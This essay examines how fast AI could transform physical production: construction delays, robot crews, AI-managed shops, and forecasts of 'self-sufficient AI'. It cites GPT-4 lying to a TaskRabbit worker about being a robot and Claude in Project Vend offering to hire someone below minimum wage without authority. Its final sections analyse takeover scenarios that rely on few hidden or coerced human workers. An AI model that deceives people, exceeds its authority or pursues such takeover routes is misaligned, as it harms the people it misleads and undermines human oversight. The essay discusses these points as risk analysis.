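The table solves this for an economy that could grow at 0.8 a year without delays, and for one with equipment twice as productive.

| Delay | Growth if $r$ = 0.8 | Doubling time | Growth if $r$ = 1.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 1.60 | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.98 | 8 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.75 | 11 months |
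| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.54 | 15 months |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 35 months | 0.32 | 26 months |

Better machines help much less when construction delays are long. Making equipment twice as productive doubles the growth rate if there is no delay, but raises it by only a third if the delay is five years. An economy with very good robots and slow construction would gain more from building faster than from improving its robots.

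In Binder's full model, only buildings and other structures take long to finish. With an average delay of six months for structures and just over one month for equipment, he gets a growth rate of 0.63 a year, or a doubling time of 13 months instead of 10.5. When he gives each industry its own delay, he gets a similar rate, 0.68.

A six-month delay in this sense allows about a year for construction. The first steel on a site sits unused for the whole year and the last parts for almost no time, so the average delay is about half the building time. Binder's example of fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which he says took 168 days to build, so the average delay would be under three months. Most factories take one to two years. Even in Shanghai, almost a year passed between the ground-breaking in January 2019 and the first deliveries at the end of December, because Tesla also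 had to install the machines and get them working.

Binder excludes the long queues for turbines and transformers from these delays. This is reasonable for estimating his long-run growth rate, because a customer who is waiting for a transformer has not yet used the steel and copper that will go into it. It is less reasonable if the rest of the site is ready. Epoch values the equipment and buildings at Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, and nearly all of that would have stood idle without power. A missing transformer worth a few million dollars can also leave a site idle. Builders can avoid this by ordering the parts with the longest waits first, but they must then know years in advance what they will need.

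### What could robot crews speed up?

AI systems could shorten much of the planning without any robots. Before a grid operator connects a new site, its engineers have to simulate how the site would affect the network, and when a developer withdraws a project, the engineers may have to repeat the simulations for other projects. An AI system that did these studies in hours would shorten the wait, but it could not build the new power lines or make landowners agree to them. Binder's fastest scenarios assume that permits take no time. Eliminating the wait for permits would be a political decision, and the lawsuit in Mississippi suggests people living nearby would contest it.

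The main advantage of robots on a building site would be that they could work day and night. Suppose a factory takes 18 months to build, with 15 months of work at 40 hours a week and 3 months of waiting that no crew can shorten, such as for concrete to harden. Robots working 168 hours a week would finish in about six and a half months at human speed, or about ten months at half that speed. The saving would be smaller on rush projects such as data centres, where people often already work in shifts. Binder thinks that robot crews and better logistics could get most structures built in three to six months.

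Sending more robots to the site helps only until they get in each other's way. Builders can avoid some of the crowding by making large sections in factories and assembling them on site, as xAI did when it got its power plant ready-made on trailers. Testing is harder to shorten, because a new furnace needs time for its lining to cure and engineers have to bring a power plant up to full load in stages.

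Robots already do some construction work, mostly single tasks that repeat over a large area:

- At the Naruse dam in northern Japan, the contractor Kajima runs self-driving dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers, which a few people supervise from a control room.
- TyBot, an American machine, ties together the steel bars in bridge decks after people have laid them out.
- Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings for pipes and cable trays, and a worker moves it from room to room.
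- Maximo, another American robot, lifts solar panels into place on solar farms.

None of these machines can take over a whole site, and the humanoid that struggled with a paint roller is far from replacing an electrician. But solar farm work is unusually easy to automate. Crews drive thousands of identical posts into open ground, fix panels to them and connect the cables, and machines can already do the first two steps. Solar farms also take far less time to build than nuclear plants, which need five years or more even in China. Robots may therefore speed up solar construction before most other kinds.

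A data centre is harder for robots to build because much of the work is pulling heavy, floppy cables through crowded spaces, joining pipes and connecting thousands of wires. A robot that could do an electrician's job would shorten more projects than a faster bulldozer would, since the shell of the building is rarely the cause of delay. xAI started with an existing shell and still needed almost eight months to get the first chips running.

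## How many people would an AI-run economy still need?

Until robots can do an electrician's job, an AI system running a building project will need people to do the work. It could still raise output by giving them better instructions. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar call this AI-directed human labour and expect it to come before fully automated robot factories. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch the job and advise them as they worked. It could also use the recordings to improve a whole factory, and change everyone's schedule when one crew on a large project fell behind. This stage could begin as soon as AI systems can manage the work.

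### A tenfold gain from better instructions

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains:

- About 2 for more productive workers. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and American labourers' pay ranges from $13 to $26 an hour.
- About 3 for better-run organisations, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
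- About 2 for more manual workers, as people who used to do mental work switch to manual jobs.

The product is 12, which they round to ten, and they call the whole calculation rough. A tenfold rise would equal about three years of growth at Binder's central rate for an automated economy, but it could happen only once.

The first two gains overlap. A top firm is productive partly because it hires good workers, so multiplying the two gains counts part of the advantage twice. Top firms also tend to have better machines, which advice can't supply, and a worker on an assembly line can't work faster than the line moves.

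The third gain is possible in a rich country. About a fifth of Americans with jobs work in construction, repair, production or transport, so doubling their number would mean moving roughly 35 million people into these jobs. Countries where most people already do manual work have much less room for this. The new workers would also need equipment. They could run existing factories at night, but electricians working at the same time would each need their own tools.

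A simple formula shows how much a shortage of machines would matter:

$$Y = f\,(wn)^{0.6}$$

Here $Y$ is the increase in output, $f$ the gain from better organisation, $w$ the gain per worker and $n$ the increase in the number of workers. The exponent reflects a common assumption that 1 per cent more labour, with the same machines, raises output by about 0.6 per cent. The smaller gains in the table are only illustrative.

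| Assumptions | Workers | Organisation | Number of workers | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar's gains, enough machines | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12-fold |
| The same gains, no extra machines | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7-fold |
| Smaller gains, enough machines | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5-fold |
| Smaller gains, no extra machines | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.3-fold |

Tenfold therefore looks too high, but even the last row equals about 60 years of growth at 2 per cent a year.

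Experiments with guided workers support the idea on narrow tasks. In a trial that Akhil Narang and colleagues published in JAMA Cardiology in 2021, eight nurses with no experience of ultrasound scanned patients' hearts by following instructions from AI software on how to move the probe. Of 240 scans, 237 were good enough to judge the size of the heart's main pumping chamber. In a smaller test, described by Magid Abraham and Marco Annunziata in Harvard Business Review in 2017, a headset that displayed each step improved a General Electric technician's performance at wiring a control box by 34 per cent. Guidance can clearly make a beginner useful, but neither experiment tested the harder task of doubling the output of people who already know their jobs.

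### AI managers and their human staff

Several small businesses have tested whether an AI system can manage people. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office, consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude could request physical labour by email, and staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, restocked the shop.

The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. A second phase used newer models and better software, and required Claude to check prices and delivery times before it made an offer. The shop then rarely had a losing week. But according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it still needed "a great deal of human support" to move the goods and to rescue Claude from bad decisions. When an employee reported shoplifting, for example, Claude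 tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour. This was well below California's minimum wage, and Claude had no authority to hire anyone.

Andon Labs has given AI agents the authority to hire people, with some limits. Fortune (2026) describes an agent that advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers. AI agents can therefore hire people through the same websites and phone lines as any other employer. They can also use services made for them, such as RentAHuman, a website launched in early 2026 where AI agents can book people for errands.

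Managing the staff afterwards has gone less well. At a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, arranged the electricity, the internet connection and a permit for outdoor tables, but then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000, some of it on one-off setup costs. Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited memory, since Mona lost track of orders it had already placed. According to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode.

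In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude, $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written months earlier. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs had to tell Luna to look up its own rules before Luna recommended dismissal. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out. By September, Luna had $60,000 left. In Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), one clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions because following them would have left the shop floor empty.

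In these shops the workers mostly corrected the AI, the reverse of what Davidson and Hadshar expect. The experiments are small and had no similar shop with a human manager for comparison, and newer models may have better memory. Still, the experiments show that the remaining obstacles to this first stage are memory and judgement, which AI companies can improve without building any robots.

### If everyone died

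An AI system that manages people well still needs them. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers when AI will stop needing people. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself until it reached hard physical limits, even if "every human being suddenly dropped dead".

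Today's AI systems would fail this test quickly. They would probably lose power first, within days, as plants ran out of fuel or shut down after faults that nobody repaired. Even with reliable power, the chips would gradually fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled one chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of the chips in a year, and half in a little over seven years.

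A self-sufficient population would also have to grow. Cotra suggests it could begin by making its software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and then chips, and build the data centres and power plants to run them. To last for centuries, it would have to find new materials when old ones ran out and protect itself against dangers such as solar storms.

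This condition is much stronger than AGI and differs from what people usually mean by a factory without workers. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has long been able to run a plant unsupervised for up to 30 days, but other companies supply the parts and the electricity, and people do the repairs.

| Milestone | Condition | What people may still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost | All the physical work |
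| Factory without workers | One plant runs unattended | Supply and repair it |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI systems could maintain and expand themselves if everyone died | Nothing essential |
| AI production supremacy | The industries that make and run AI would produce more without people | Nothing useful |

Self-sufficiency also depends on what companies have built. AI systems might be able to run power stations through robots while people still did that work, and the systems could then struggle if those people disappeared. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations within a couple of years of being able to, because they are eager to adopt AI and face little regulation.

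### When people only get in the way

The last milestone in the table comes from a later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, which defines three stages for any industry. Let $Y$ be its output with both people and AI, $Y_m$ its output if the people left, and $Y_h$ its output if the AI systems were removed. The stages are

$$\text{adequacy: } Y_m > 0, \qquad \text{parity: } Y_m > Y_h, \qquad \text{supremacy: } Y_m > Y$$

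In farming, $Y_m$ is still zero because tractors and harvesters, however much they add to the harvest, would stand idle without people. Machines have reached supremacy in chess, where a person playing alongside a computer makes its game worse unless they accept every move it suggests.

AI production means the whole chain needed to make and run AI systems, including chip plants, their suppliers and power stations. Adequacy in AI production would not be quite enough for self-sufficiency. Suppose an AI population runs on 10 million chips and loses 9 per cent of them a year. It would need 900,000 new chips a year to stay the same size. If automated plants could make 100,000 a year without people, they would have reached adequacy, but the population would still shrink.

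Supremacy goes well beyond self-sufficiency, because people would get in the way even at the tasks they now do best. Making AI takes such a wide range of physical skills that Cotra expects AI systems with supremacy in it to outperform people at almost any physical goal an outsider could measure, from mining ore to launching a rocket. She adds that every country would by then rely completely on automated armed forces, so AI systems could easily take over if they were inclined to. The breadth of the supply chain supports the first claim fairly well. The second also depends on politics, since a government could keep people in its army and accept a somewhat weaker force, though its rivals might not do the same.

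### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee gave very different forecasts for self-sufficient AI in 2026.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Might happen | Not plausible |
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10 to 20% |

If the chance were the same every year, Cotra's forecast would imply an annual chance of almost 7 per cent or more, and Lee's would imply about half a per cent or less.

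Cotra told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI systems will probably outperform the best human experts at every task that can be done remotely. She thinks they could then direct human workers to build robots, and that within perhaps a year or two the robots could do all the work of making more AI, which would make AI self-sufficient.

That is very fast compared with the four and a half years TSMC needed for one plant in Arizona. But a self-sufficient population need not be large. If all humans died, it would have the world's mines, power grids and warehouses, far more than it needed at first, and could rely partly on salvage. The limits on copper and electricity therefore matter less here than for doubling the economy. The work would be difficult because it is so varied, since the AI systems would have to replace every essential part that wore out.

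The forecasts differ partly because Lee has more doubts than Cotra about robots' bodies. Cotra asked him whether it would be right to extrapolate if robot bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing is predictable once it takes off, but said that production of a robot whose elbow motor wears out within a week would never take off. They also disagree about how easily AI systems could acquire chipmakers' unwritten know-how.

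In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says that people who expect slow change look at the past 150 years, when economic growth in the richest countries stayed near 2 per cent a year despite the arrival of electricity, television and computers, while people who expect fast change look at the past 10,000 years, over which growth sped up many times. Each side also has a reason to dismiss the other's arguments, since the first has heard many predictions of a revolution that did not come and the second has heard of many bottlenecks that were overcome. This helps explain why sharing arguments has changed so few minds.

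Both forecasters named evidence that would change their forecasts. Cotra would choose a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated, but Astra's results show it advancing. Lee would choose an earlier one if humanoids, even mediocre ones, quickly became common. Shipments are rising quickly, but few of the robots do factory work, and many robot hands still wear out within weeks. The evidence so far favours Cotra on software but does little to reduce Lee's concern about repair.

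Cotra's date looks early because robot hands, repairs, chipmaking and the supply of spare parts would all have to be solved within ten years, and a problem with any one of them could delay self-sufficiency. Lee's median of 50 years looks late, since at least one obstacle would have to remain unsolved after decades of effort by AI systems that may be much better engineers than people.

### Machines that grow

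Cotra's forecast does not depend entirely on robots, because she thinks superintelligent AI might instead design tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, with people and robots doing the laboratory work. Davidson and Hadshar place nanotechnology last, after robot factories. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes the same stage as "atomically precise manufacturing".

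Small machines can grow faster because they have more surface area relative to their volume. A cube with sides of length $L$ has a surface area of $6L^2$ and a volume of $L^3$, so its surface area per unit of volume is $6/L$. A cube half as wide can therefore take in twice as much material for its weight. Some bacteria double within hours, while rats take about six weeks.

But bacteria only make more bacteria. Such machines could sustain AI systems only if they could also build computers or together act as one. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the machines might eventually stop multiplying and start building larger equipment, either because they were designed to or because an AI system instructed them to.

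Biologists are a long way from designing anything like this. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, but they did not know what 149 of those genes did. They also had to put its DNA into an existing cell. Cotra replies that human progress is a poor guide to what a far more intelligent system could discover, so she can't put the probability very low. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades. Experiments would take up much of that time, because even a perfect design has to be grown and tested.

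### Thousands of people or millions?

AI systems might need far fewer people long before they could do without them. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She thinks it plausible that millions of robots could sustain an AI population with the help of only thousands of people, who would do unskilled work while an AI system instructed them through an earpiece. Lee agrees that something like this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, provided people would put up with it. But he expects that it would take at least millions of people, and perhaps tens or hundreds of millions.

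Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire people for the rest and then expand. The next table starts from 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess, and shows how many would be left.

| Share of the work automated | People needed, AI industry at its present size | People needed, industry ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 million | 15 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 3 million |
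| 99.9% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Machines would have to do about 99.99 per cent of today's work to reduce the number of people needed to thousands, and an even larger share if the industry grew. Lee's range of automation would still require hundreds of thousands to millions of people.

The number of separate sites also sets a minimum on how many people are needed. Keeping one person on site at all hours takes about four workers, so four thousand people could staff about a thousand sites, but ASML alone has roughly 5,000 suppliers. The workers would also need food, housing and doctors, which would require more people or robots.

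Lee is therefore probably right about today's supply chain. But he counts what a modern civilisation needs, and AI systems could do without most of its products. They could also stockpile rare parts, use older chips that are easier to make, and put essential plants close together. Thousands of people might be enough after such a redesign, though the redesign would take many people and several years.

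### Why the number matters for AI risk

Some researchers worry that AI systems could pursue goals that conflict with people's and end up killing everyone. An AI system that needed people to run its power stations would lose its own power supply by doing so. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI systems to wipe out humanity and survive. Dependence on people gives some protection, but only if the system recognizes that dependence and aims to survive.

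AI systems' dependence on human labour protects people much less against a takeover that leaves them alive than against one that kills them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly seize control of the world and keep it while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of people they controlled. Workers can use that dependence as leverage only if they know whom they are working for, can act together and can withstand the consequences of refusing.

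The fewer people an AI-run economy needs, the easier they would be to hide, guard and pay. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be impossible to hide and hard to guard, and paying 30 million of them $50,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion a year. Three thousand people could live in one small town, and paying them $200,000 each would cost $600 million a year, about half of Anthropic's monthly computing bill at Colossus 2 and its predecessor. Cotra argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a takeover could rely on a few willing helpers or on forced labor.

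Some people might help an AI without knowing it. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Researchers had set up the test and helped the model, but the exchange shows how little an online worker may know about a customer.

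AI's dependence on people can also be temporary. AI systems that still needed people could use them, openly or in secret, to build the robots that would replace them. They may not have to, because companies already have good commercial reasons to reduce the human labour in chip plants and power stations. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. She also expects the last stage to be hard to recognise, since a few people would still be doing odd jobs and nobody would be sure whether they were essential. She wants researchers to map the AI supply chain, starting with questions such as how automated TSMC's plants already are, and to track how many people it still needs.
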